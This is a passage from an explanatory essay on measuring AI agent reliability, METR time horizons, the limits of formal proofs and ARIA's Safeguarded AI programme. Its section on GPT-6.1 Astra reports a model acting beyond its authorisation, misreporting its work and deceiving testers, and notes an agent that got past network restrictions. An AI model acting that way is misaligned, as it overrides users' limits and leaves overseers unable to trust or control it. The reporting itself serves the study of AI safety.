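The conclusion held after these corrections. With newer models, the Princeton team again found clear gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. However, these results come from the same team and the same two benchmarks, and they do not cover models released after May 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. Khanal (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested 10 models on long tasks and also recommends measuring reliability alongside capability. This supports measuring the two separately, but it is a weaker claim than saying that reliability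 lags behind capability.

In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give reasons why they could be wrong. If the trend at that time continued linearly, agents would be perfectly reliable within three years. They doubt that it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also concede that unpredictable failures might not matter if they became rare enough. For unsupervised, high-stakes work, they put that threshold somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy.

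The study is good evidence that a more accurate agent can still be erratic or unable to recognise its own failures. It is weaker evidence of how far reliability lags behind accuracy, because a different scale or choice of metrics could change the gap considerably.

### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a different measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert would need, and agents that succeed are usually several times faster. METR fits this curve to each agent's results:

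probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cut the horizon by a factor of almost 11. Extending the same curve would put the 99% horizon at about 7 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

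A 50% horizon does not distinguish the steady agent from the erratic one. In METR's tests on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its outcome consistency on these tasks would be at least two-thirds, so it is closer to the steady agent.

METR (2026) later increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. On this larger set, it put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon at roughly an hour, again shorter by a factor of about ten. METR also finds that the two horizons have grown at similar rates.

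These results support part of the Princeton team's argument. Requiring a higher success rate still rules out most long tasks. But the 80% horizon does not seem to be falling further behind, and agents now do longer tasks at both success rates. However, the 80% horizon is an average and does not measure whether agents break rules or recognise their mistakes.

METR warns that the numbers are imprecise. The confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, mainly because the results depend on which tasks are included. Without the public tasks, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes. For recent models, fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizon by up to 100%, so the two horizons may differ by much less than a factor of ten.

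Better performance on short tasks can even lower a model's 50% horizon. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises the estimated success rate on long tasks. If Claude Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon would have almost doubled.

The length of METR's tasks also limits its measurements. None of the tasks takes people more than 30 hours, and METR has warned since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR has found that agents do worse on messier work, so a company cannot assume the same time horizons for its own tasks.

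### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model intended for longer tasks with less human help, because of how it behaved in tests. The company had planned to launch it in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, in internal tests the model was better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set.

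OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra model sometimes carried on without asking for permission, or used external tools when that could be unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and OpenAI found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

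OpenAI had trained the model to give up less easily, which Jain described as a trade-off because an agent that keeps looking for ways around obstacles may also find ways around its restrictions. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks would reward this persistence, so compliance needs to be measured separately.

On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training got past its network restrictions, and OpenAI disclosed the incident five days later. The agent was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI based its decision to pause Astra's release on tests of Astra's own behaviour.

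The case shows that a developer can withhold a capable model based on behavioural evidence, without proof that it is unsafe or a completed safety case of the kind OpenAI had proposed that month. OpenAI set the standard for release and ran the tests itself. The three news reports give no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often the model exceeded its authority or how far it was from meeting the standard.

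This kind of evidence supports withholding a model much more strongly than releasing one, because a few clear violations disprove the claim that an agent always stays within its authority, while tests that find no violations do not prove it.

### Why a good average is not a guarantee

If an agent solved all 26 airline tasks in all five runs, the zero-failure calculation would give an upper bound of about 2.3% on its failure rate, with 95% confidence, if all 130 runs were independent. But the runs repeat the same 26 tasks, and counting each task once raises the bound to about 11%. Showing 99.9% accuracy with the same confidence would take about 3,000 different tasks without a failure, and showing 99.999% would take about 300,000.

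Those tasks would also have to resemble the ones the agent will receive. An airline can sample last year's customer requests, but that sample will not include requests that follow next year's change in refund policy.

Average success on ordinary requests is an especially poor guide to how an agent will handle deliberate attacks, which Rabanser and colleagues left out of their study. Suppose one wording in a million makes the agent refund a ticket twice. Ordinary customers will almost never use that wording, so the agent's measured success rate will be excellent, but a fraudster who finds it can use it in every request.

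## Whether a proof can guarantee behaviour in the world

Unlike a test on last year's requests, a proof can cover requests that nobody has made yet, because it covers every case that fits its assumptions. But it covers them in a model. Sceptics have argued since the 1970s that this limits what a proof can tell anyone about a working machine. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A proof relates a program, or a model of a program, to a specification.
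2. Programs, models and specifications are descriptions. None of them is the running machine or the world around it.
3. Logic alone cannot establish that a description fits what it describes.
4. Therefore no proof by itself guarantees how a machine will behave in the world.

The delivery robot that ran out of charge on an unmodelled ramp is a small example. The argument is valid and its premises are hard to deny, but it concludes only that a proof cannot guarantee behaviour in the world by itself. If engineers can measure how closely a description fits the world, they can combine those measurements with a proof to get a guarantee.

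### The debate of 1979 to 1988

According to McCarthy's *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), Alan Turing proved a small program correct as early as 1948. By the 1970s some computer scientists hoped to do the same for large programs. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) attacked that hope, mainly by comparing program proofs with proofs in mathematics.

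De Millo and colleagues argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, restate it, generalise it and use it. They described an American and a Japanese group who announced contradictory results in topology, exchanged proofs, and could not find a mistake in each other's work. The Japanese group went back to reconsider the problem only after a third group had reached the American result by another route. De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would give a program proof that kind of attention, because program proofs are long and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof with the message "VERIFIED", and they predicted that the message would never appear for a real program.

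That prediction was wrong. Researchers have since verified seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler. A small program checks such proofs, so nobody has to read them line by line. People still have to trust the checker and understand the theorem, but thousands of proofs can share one checker, so it gets some of the scrutiny that mathematicians give an important proof. Leslie Lamport, who answered the article in a *Letter to the Editor* in 1979, later wrote that it had compared sensible engineering with a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held, though he said there had been quite a few of them.

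Two of the article's other objections have held up better. The first is that requirements start out informal and programs are formal, so a person has to translate one into the other, and no proof covers that step. The second is that a proof that a program matches its specification is worth little unless people derived the two independently. This matters more now that a language model can write both. If the model misinterprets a request, it can put the same mistake in both, and the proof will still succeed.

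*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) centres its argument on the gap between model and world. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. The people assessing the threat decided that an attack was unlikely, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Smith argued that a correctness proof would not have prevented the false alarm, because the designers had not foreseen the moon's reflection.

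Smith explains that every program works from a model, which has to leave things out to be useful. For example, some traffic lights detect vehicles by their metal, and a bicycle contains too little to trigger them. The program's actions still take place on the actual road. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program corresponds to its model, but Smith saw no theory of how the model corresponds to the world.

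He also warned that designers may retreat to specifications they can prove a program meets, such as raising the voltage on a line by 3 volts, even though people need to know whether the program launches a missile only if an attack is real.

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer gave the most general argument that a proof cannot guarantee how a program will behave in the world. He argued that a proof can settle what an abstract machine does, but that people can know the physical effects of running a program on a real computer only from experience. For example, a proof that a program adds 2 and 2 correctly does not rule out a faulty chip that outputs 5.

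In *Fetzer*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) reads Fetzer as claiming that program verification is impossible, and offers a short refutation. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification permits everything, the proof takes one step, even for a program on real hardware. This refutes the claim of impossibility, but it relies on a specification that requires nothing of the machine. Fetzer later wrote that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. On that reading, a program proof has the same standing as the stress calculation for a bridge. De Millo and colleagues remark that engineers trust the stress equations because they see bridges that stand.

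### What defenders of proof can reply

One reply is that a proof removes whole classes of error at once. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, bases its call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), on this argument. Attackers look for inputs that make code behave in ways its designers did not intend. If a proof confines the code to its specification, no such inputs exist. ARIA cites HACMS, a US military research programme whose verified software withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter.

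The reply largely answers the sceptical argument for errors of this kind. Chip makers build and test processors to match a published description, so people make this part of the world fit the model, which they can't do with weather or pedestrians. The fit is still imperfect. ARIA notes that compilers can introduce bugs that weren't in the source code, that processor descriptions are often ambiguous prose, and that hardware can leak information in ways those descriptions omit. It also excludes deception of staff, wrongly configured systems and tampering with suppliers from its claim. By the estimates it cites, attacks on code alone account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so perfect code would not eliminate most of that cost.

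Defenders also reply that a proof makes its assumptions explicit, so people can check them. But a proof exposes an assumption about the world only if its specification refers to the world, and someone with the right knowledge still has to read that assumption. Suppose someone had tried to prove that the Thule system reports an attack only when missiles are in the air. The proof would have needed the assumption that nothing except missiles returns such an echo, and an astronomer who read that might have thought of the moon. If the specification had required only that six particular radar patterns trigger the alarm, the proof would have needed no assumption about the sky.

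A related reply is that a verified system has fewer places where a failure can start. This is true, but the benefit depends on what causes the failures. Suppose a system fails in 10 of every 10,000 runs, 9 times through coding errors and once through a false assumption. A proof that rules out the coding errors reduces the failures to 1. If coding errors cause only 1 of the 10 failures, the same proof leaves 9. The system's owners can learn which case applies only from experience with the system.

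People can also lose the benefit by trusting the proof too much. De Millo and colleagues quote the designers of Euclid, a programming language for verified programs, who made no special provision for handling run-time errors because verified programs should not have any. A runtime monitor with a fallback is useful because it can still act when an assumption behind the planner's proof is false.

These replies show that proofs are worth having, but they do not refute the conclusion that a proof by itself guarantees nothing about the world, and most defenders would not claim that they do.

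### Guaranteed Safe AI

A group of AI and verification researchers has proposed making the model of the world an explicit part of the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce:

- The **world model** describes how the AI system affects its environment and how the environment behaves.
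- The **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** provides the assurance that the system satisfies the specification in the world model. This can be a proof or a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The world model has to include every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should over-approximate these effects. It does not have to model the whole world, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system. For example, a model for preventing a robot from hitting a shelf can leave out the shelf's colour.

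This definition accepts the sceptics' first premise, since the guarantee holds relative to the world model. A simple inequality shows what else a claim about the world needs:

P(violation in the world) ≤ ε + δ

Here ε is the upper limit that the verifier establishes in the model, and δ is the most by which the model can understate the true probability. Better proofs and faster computers can reduce ε, but reducing δ requires evidence about the world.

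Small errors in the model add up over a long run. If the model's probabilities for the next state can be wrong by 1 in 10,000 at every step, δ can reach 10% after 1,000 steps. A proof that ε is one in a million would then add almost no assurance. Over-approximation avoids this problem, because δ is zero if the model allows for everything that can really happen. But someone has to know that the model does allow for everything, and it may allow for so much that the verifier can't prove anything useful.

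### How much of the world the model needs

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that nobody has anything like a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Even with such rules, he argues, a verifier could hardly get accurate enough data about starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and he is puzzled that leading advocates of verification for AI safety mostly dismiss them.

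The proposal does not require complete rules. An engineer can put a reliable upper limit on a robot's stopping distance without a complete theory of how rubber behaves. The point about starting conditions is harder to answer, because over-approximating them helps only if someone knows how wide to make the range.

The objection is strongest for the specifications that matter most in debates about advanced AI. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds discusses proposals that would require predicting how molecules affect the human body. He compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since researchers do not know what much of human RNA does. He favours using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for other AI safety work.

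In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry list modelling the environment as the first of five challenges. The others are writing formal specifications, modelling systems that learn, making verification tools scale to large systems, and designing systems to be correct from the start. Modelling the environment is difficult partly because designers may not know which variables to include. They can account for a wet floor by allowing a wide range of floor friction, but widening that range will never account for a child who climbs over the fence. Someone can take these challenges seriously without thinking them hopeless, as Seshia later co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal.

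The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest, since both accept that a proof is about a model. They disagree about whether people can model the relevant part of the world with a known error, which means finding a trustworthy value for δ in the inequality.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million ARIA programme running from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. David Dalrymple, the proposal's lead author, was its first director. He planned to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical industries behind a "gatekeeper" that would let the AI's output through only with a mathematical guarantee.

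Nine teams set out to apply the idea, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of the Oxford teams is developing reinforcement learning to coordinate millions of car batteries, heat pumps and other devices on Britain's power grid. Grid operators have not adopted this kind of AI because it lacks safety guarantees.

The programme has since changed course twice. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI systems and moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the programme then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical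 systems and turned to cybersecurity. The existing ones continue to their scheduled end. Eight new projects, with £22 million, will try to verify widely used software and hardware.

Nora Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, gives a further reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

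The change is not evidence for Dickson's view, because none of these reasons is that the teams tried and failed to model physical systems. But it moves most of the new money to software, where the model fits the world best, so the programme will provide less evidence about the disputed premise than its founders intended.

Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. Language models could greatly reduce this work, and they need not be trustworthy, because a proof checker rejects invalid proofs. ARIA cites a test with 12,504 formal specifications in which language models wrote verified programs for 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. Reducing the work would also answer De Millo and colleagues' complaint that every change to a program makes its old proof useless,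 because a model could produce a new one.

The test supplied the specifications, however, so its results say nothing about whether people can write good ones. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes how a team used AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that

decompress(compress(x)) = x for every file x.

Files are strings of bits, so the model fits them exactly. But a program that stores every file unchanged also satisfies this property, so a user who wants smaller files needs a further requirement.

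Ammann expects this problem to grow as AI systems take over the search for proofs, because trust will then depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to check. The programme funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Shuvendu Lahiri's *Intent formalization*, a March 2026 paper on the programme's reading list, calls turning what people want into formal specifications a "grand challenge" in its subtitle. ARIA has also planned for wrong specifications in its cybersecurity projects, where an independent team spends one week of each eight-week cycle trying to break into what the others have verified.

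### A warehouse robot and a personal assistant

Suppose a warehouse robot drives at 2 m/s in an area fenced off from people, and its specification is that it never hits a shelf. Engineers prove that it meets this specification if it always stops within 1.2 m of starting to brake. They then test 3,000 emergency stops, with loads and floor conditions as varied as in normal use, and every stop is shorter than 1.2 m. By the zero-failure calculation, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 stop in 1,000 is longer than 1.2 m.

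If the proof's other assumptions hold, ε is zero and δ is below 0.001 for each emergency stop. The sceptics are right that logic did not supply the bound on δ, but the engineers can improve it with more tests or wider aisles. The robot can also compare each stop with the model while it works, and slow down if its stopping distances start to grow. Smith himself pointed out that a system can learn how good its model is by acting, if it can sense the results and survive small mistakes. The Thule station's operators could not have learned about the moon this way, because they would have had to launch missiles.

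Suppose a company wants to guarantee that a personal assistant, an AI agent with access to a user's email and bank account, never harms its user's interests. The user asks it to turn down a job offer. Whether that harms her depends on what she values and on what both jobs would have been like years later. A proof would need a world model that could predict her life and other people's decisions.

The company can't measure the error of such a model the way the engineers measured stopping distances. Until it defines harm, it can't count failures, so there is no δ to estimate. Nobody can observe how her life would have gone if she had taken the job, either.

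ARIA's thesis suggests that a specification could, for example, limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. If the assistant fails to renew the user's home insurance, it still meets this specification, because she is no worse off than if it had done nothing, even though her house is uninsured. ARIA also funds research on how the people affected by a system could agree on acceptable risks. Their agreement would make a specification more legitimate, but it would not make the user's future easier to predict.

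The company can still prove narrower properties, for example that the assistant never sends an email without the user's approval or pays out more than $500 a month. Like Smith's 3 volts, these properties concern what the computer does, and the company can prove them without modelling the user. They prevent some harms, but an assistant that satisfies all of them can still give ruinous advice.

A proof can guarantee behaviour in an environment that includes people if the guarantee doesn't depend on what they do. Suppose a street has 30 electric cars and a transformer that can supply 10 chargers at once. A controller that never runs more than 10 at once protects the transformer whatever the owners do, so the proof needs only facts about electrical equipment, which engineers can measure. A guarantee that every car will be fully charged by seven in the morning also depends on when people come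 home and how far they have driven. Engineers can estimate this from last year's records, but a new electricity tariff could suddenly change people's habits, and nobody would know by how much until it had happened.

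## Why research has produced more demonstrations than guarantees

Nobody can guarantee that every car on that street will be fully charged by seven, because that depends on what people do. But unpredictable people are only part of the reason guarantees are scarce. Planning software for spacecraft does not have to account for commuters or pedestrians, and its failures can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, yet engineers trust it mainly because of tests.

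Chien reviewed how NASA projects checked autonomy software, from Remote Agent in 1999 to a planner for the Perseverance Mars rover in 2022. In every case, most of the effort went into testing and informal methods such as code reviews and safety analyses. With a few exceptions, the only formal methods were static analysers, which scan source code for common mistakes such as reading past the end of a list. A static analyser may find a mistake that would crash a planner, but not one that makes it schedule a picture while the camera points the wrong way.

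### Technical difficulty

Chien attributes the limited use of formal methods to four problems: specification, representation, tractability and expertise.

To prove that a planner returns valid plans, engineers need formal descriptions of the domain model, the planning algorithm and the property to be proved. The planner already needs the domain model, but engineers write the other two mainly for the proof, and writing them takes a great deal of work.

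A spacecraft is hard to represent because its model has to cover shapes and directions, continuous quantities as well as on-off switches, and time at several resolutions. Each of these is difficult for formal tools to handle, and space missions often need all of them at once.

A proof often requires an exhaustive search, which can become intractable because of state explosion. Engineers can instead search part of the state space for violations. This can cover more cases than ordinary testing in the same time, but it cannot show that no violations exist.

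Formal methods also need experts. World-class specialists did the concurrency analysis for the Curiosity rover, and most projects probably have no one with comparable expertise.

Flight software is usually written under restrictions that make it easier to analyse. For example, programs may reserve memory only when they start, so their memory use stays bounded. Brat and Jonsson, in *Challenges in verification and validation of autonomous systems for space exploration*, point out that hardly any such restrictions hold for autonomous systems. A planner builds lists and trees whose size nobody knows in advance.

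The best evidence for this explanation is that people wanted stronger assurance and did not get it. According to Brat and Jonsson, mission managers prefer to fly what has flown before, and new technology has little chance unless it comes with strong guarantees of safety and reliability. Their caution is understandable, since NASA lost both Mars Surveyor missions of 1998, which together cost over $300 million, even though the systems on board were fairly simple. Managers were also slow to accept MAPGEN, a program that helped staff on Earth plan each day's work for the Mars Exploration Rovers. Validation was one of the critical obstacles, and the team overcame it with careful testing.

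Testing also has serious weaknesses, however. Chien cites 0.1 remaining defects per 1,000 lines of code for the space shuttle's highly verified software and 1.4 in a broader survey. At those rates, the Perseverance planner's 56,000 lines would contain about 6 to 78 defects after testing. Chien therefore expects formal methods to become essential as autonomy software grows.

Formal tools get easier to use as people work on them, so they may be hard to use today partly because researchers earlier chose to work on other things.

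### What competitions reward

Researchers have an incentive to improve whatever their field measures. Suppose a planner solves 230 tasks in a competition, but only 220 in the time allowed if it also writes certificates. If the competition ranks planners by tasks solved, the developers lose places by supplying better evidence.

There are signs in several fields that research has produced more demonstrations than guarantees. SobolBox could get a perfect score on two neural-network benchmarks with unsound "proofs", and the main figure reported for a language-model agent is still usually its average success rate. Even many studies of robot testing lack a rigorous measure of how well their methods work.

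These examples show what people measure, but not what researchers would do under other rules. Organisers usually come from the field they judge, and they may count solved tasks because users care about them or because nobody can yet supply anything better. To tell whether researchers produce demonstrations because those are rewarded or because guarantees are harder to produce, we need a case in which the rules changed.

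### Experimental and operational systems

Research groups mostly build experimental systems, and an experiment can go ahead on weaker evidence if someone can stop it safely. Operators could take back control from Remote Agent, so it could run again with a known deadlock that would have been unacceptable in software with permanent control. NASA reduced the need for proof by limiting what the experiment could do.

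If that were the main cause, operational systems should come with many more guarantees than experiments, but Chien's review offers little evidence that they do. Researchers checked part of Remote Agent, an experiment, with the model checker SPIN. The Perseverance planner was to control most of the rover's activities, including when it sleeps and wakes, yet the only formal methods its developers used were static analysers. They did test it on about a year of the rover's operating data, far more than an experiment would normally have.

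The Curiosity rover is an exception. Its developers used SPIN on critical code and generated other code automatically from formal diagrams, although much of that software is not autonomous. Operational missions generally seem to require more evidence than experiments do, but mostly of the same kind. Managers' preference for what has flown before even favours demonstrations, because a successful flight is itself a demonstration.

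### New versions

Evidence about one version of a program may not apply to the next, as the Remote Agent deadlock and Waymo's school-bus fault showed.

New versions make both demonstrations and guarantees out of date, so frequent releases favour demonstrations only when guarantees take longer to produce, as they often do. Suppose a company releases a new agent every four months. A benchmark that takes a week to run gives a result that is current for most of that time, but a proof that takes six months is about an old version by the time it is finished.

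Frequent releases are a good reason not to verify a whole planner, but plan validators and runtime monitors do not depend on the planner's version, so they can still check each plan it produces.

### Separate research communities

Planning and verification researchers have different conferences, and for a long time few people worked in both fields. In 2005 Maria Fox and Derek Long, who wrote PDDL2.1, organised a workshop with Klaus Havelund, who had helped check Remote Agent, and Allen Goldberg, mainly to get the two communities to start interacting. In the preface to ICAPS's *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems* (2005), they wrote that planners were increasingly used in safety-critical systems, but that tools for verifying and validating them had received "relatively little attention".

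The two communities already had some contact. Pecheur, Visser and Simmons explain in *RIACS Workshop on the Verification and Validation of Autonomous and Adaptive Systems* that NASA had brought its engineers together with researchers at an earlier workshop because mission managers were worried about reliability. The two fields also shared methods, since planners and model checkers both search through states. Two of the 13 papers at the 2005 workshop used a model checker as a planner, and another used a planning tool for verification.

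More contact between research on automated verification and on model-based systems did not quickly produce guarantees. Brat and Jonsson wrote that work on what the two fields had in common had so far yielded few practical results. Similarly, after seven competitions in neural-network verification, researchers still cannot verify the largest robot policies.

Contact can still help when one field has a method the other lacks. The certificates of optimality by Dold and colleagues came from planning researchers in Basel working with Jakob Nordström, who had already helped apply the proof checker VeriPB to constraint programming. The separation between the fields therefore probably delayed some guarantees, but ending it does not solve the hard problems.

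### Is the gap a reasonable division of labour?

Some people would say that the shortage of guarantees is reasonable, because guarantees are expensive and many uses tolerate errors. Suppose that verifying a warehouse planner costs $500,000 and prevents 1,000 bad plans a year, each of which would cause a delay costing $50. The work would take ten years to pay for itself, and the company will probably have replaced the planner by then. For a spacecraft that costs $150 million, the same work is worth three times its price if it lowers the chance of losing the spacecraft by one percentage point.

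Demonstrating a system before verifying it can also make sense, because many prototypes never go into use and verifying all of them would waste effort. NASA kept the Earth Observing One software in service only because it had succeeded as a demonstration.

This is a good defence of most research prototypes, but a weaker one for systems whose errors harm people who had no say in the decision, such as pedestrians. A company cannot sensibly decide to tolerate failures until it knows how often they happen, and it may not find out if nobody checks the system's answers. The division of labour also works only if somebody does the second half, and the preface to the 2005 workshop suggests that too few people were doing it, even for safety-critical planners.

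### When SAT competitions began to require proofs

Competitions for SAT solvers offer a way to compare difficulty with reward. When a solver reports that a logical formula is satisfiable, it can print values that make the formula true, and anyone can check them. When it reports "unsatisfiable", a user needs a proof to check the answer. The second answer often matters more. Van Gelder explains in *Producing and Verifying Extremely Large Propositional Refutations* that when engineers use a solver for verification, satisfying values usually reveal a bug, while "unsatisfiable" means there is no bug of the kind they looked for.

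The 2005 competition had a track that required proofs of unsatisfiability, and only one solver had any success. That solver's proofs were extremely long, partly because the procedure that wrote them was needlessly inefficient. Correcting the procedure shortened the proofs by several orders of magnitude. Six solvers entered the track in 2007.

Van Gelder also describes a much simpler proof format, called reverse unit propagation. Solvers work by deriving new conditions from the original ones, and in this format they only have to write down each condition they derive. Take a formula with four conditions:

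1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

The solver's proof has two lines, "a" and "contradiction". To check the first line, the checker sets a to false. Condition 1 then requires b to be true and condition 2 requires b to be false, so a must be true. But if a is true, conditions 3 and 4 also require b to be both true and false, so no values satisfy the formula.

In Van Gelder's experiments, such a proof was typically about 5% of the size of one that spells out every step. Checking it takes more computation, but developers can add the format to an existing solver with little effort.

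In 2013 the SAT Competition required proofs in its tracks for unsatisfiable formulas. The organisers accepted several formats, and every participant chose one based on reverse unit propagation, according to the competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014). Heule and Biere report in *Satisfiability Solvers* that support for proofs then became widespread. About half the solvers in later competitions, including the strongest, could write them.

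The rule could exclude strong solvers. In 2016, a solver that exploited symmetries in the formulas could not write proofs, so its developers entered it only in a track that did not require them. *SAT Competition 2016* (Balyo, Heule and Järvisalo, 2017) reports that it won that track clearly, solving 178 problems to the runner-up's 162. The proof format could express symmetry reasoning, but the developers had not added proof output for it.

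By 2020 the SAT Competition's organisers required proofs from everyone in the main track. They allowed each solver 5,000 seconds per problem and the proof checker up to 45,000. They moved four of the 64 submissions out of the main track for invalid proofs. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) explains that the organisers exempted parallel solvers, which use many processor cores, because nobody knew a good way for them to write proofs efficiently.

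The cloud track, for solvers that run on many computers at once, did not require proofs either. *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Distributed Clause-Sharing SAT Solvers*, by Michaelson, Schreiber and colleagues, reports that such solvers gave wrong answers on four problems in the 2020 and 2021 competitions, and that nobody noticed until 2022. Judging by its file name, one of the four came from a planning task written in PDDL.

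Michaelson and colleagues then found a practical way to combine the partial proofs from all the computers. The added computing time has since become moderate. Checking the proofs during the run adds about 33% to the solving time for one kind of task on up to 1,216 processor cores, according to SAtRes' *TACAS'26* (2026). The same group's *FMCAD'26* (2026) reports that a formally verified checker takes less than 20% longer than an unverified one.

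The SAT Competition still requires proofs of unsatisfiability only in the main track, and it allows each participant one solver in the cloud track (*Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*). For the 2026 competition, Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues prepared a "Quick" version of their solver without proof checking and a "Safe" version with it (*Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026*). They entered Quick in the cloud track, so the large-scale version of Safe does not officially compete. In 2020 that track allowed 1,000 seconds per problem. With a 33% slowdown, a solver that needs 800 seconds would need about 1,060 and miss such a limit.

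| Case | Could solvers write proofs at moderate cost? | Did the track require them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special track, 2005 | No | Yes | One solver had any success |
| Tracks for unsatisfiable formulas, from 2013 | Yes | Yes | Support for proofs became widespread |
| Cloud track, 2020–2021 | No | No | Wrong answers on four problems went unnoticed |
| Cloud track, 2026 | Yes | No | A leading team entered its unchecked version |

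Rules requiring proofs seem to work once proofs are easy enough to produce. Neither difficulty nor reward explains this history alone. Proofs spread quickly once the rules required them, and a team that could supply them still left them out where they earned no reward. But the 2005 requirement achieved little until someone had repaired the procedure and simplified the format, and the organisers later exempted the solvers that could not yet comply. The last row of the table is based on a single team, which also built the Safe version without any rule requiring it.

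Outside competitions, users can also require SAT solvers to produce proofs. Biere (2022) notes that proofs are mandatory in some industrial uses, such as railway interlocking systems, which keep trains off conflicting routes.

### What this implies for planners and agents

Most planning competitions have checked plans with VAL, which requires no extra output from planners because they have to print their plans anyway. The counterpart of a proof of unsatisfiability is a certificate that no plan exists or that a given plan is optimal. Dold and colleagues write that planning researchers became interested in such certificates only recently. One earlier method for certifying optimality made the task exponentially larger, and another did not suit pattern databases. Requiring certificates from planners would therefore have been premature, as requiring proofs from SAT solvers was in 2005.

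The new format may be easy enough to try. A planning competition could open a separate track for certified answers, as the 2026 competition for pseudo-Boolean solvers does, according to CRIL, the French laboratory that announced it. If many planners entered, that would suggest certificates had been rare because nothing rewarded them, whereas if hardly any did, producing certificates probably still takes too much effort.

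The comparison with SAT is limited because a logical formula is already an exact specification. SAT researchers did not have to solve two of Chien's four problems, specification and representation, which are the worst ones for a rover or a software agent. A competition rule can't make developers prove that an agent tidied a folder the way its owner wanted, because the owner's wishes are not exactly specified.

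A benchmark for agents could still require repeated runs and a record of rule violations, as in the Princeton reliability study. Five runs per task would take about five times as much computing as one, and the benchmark would need some way of judging violations. Neither requires new mathematics, so changing the benchmark's rules would probably be enough.
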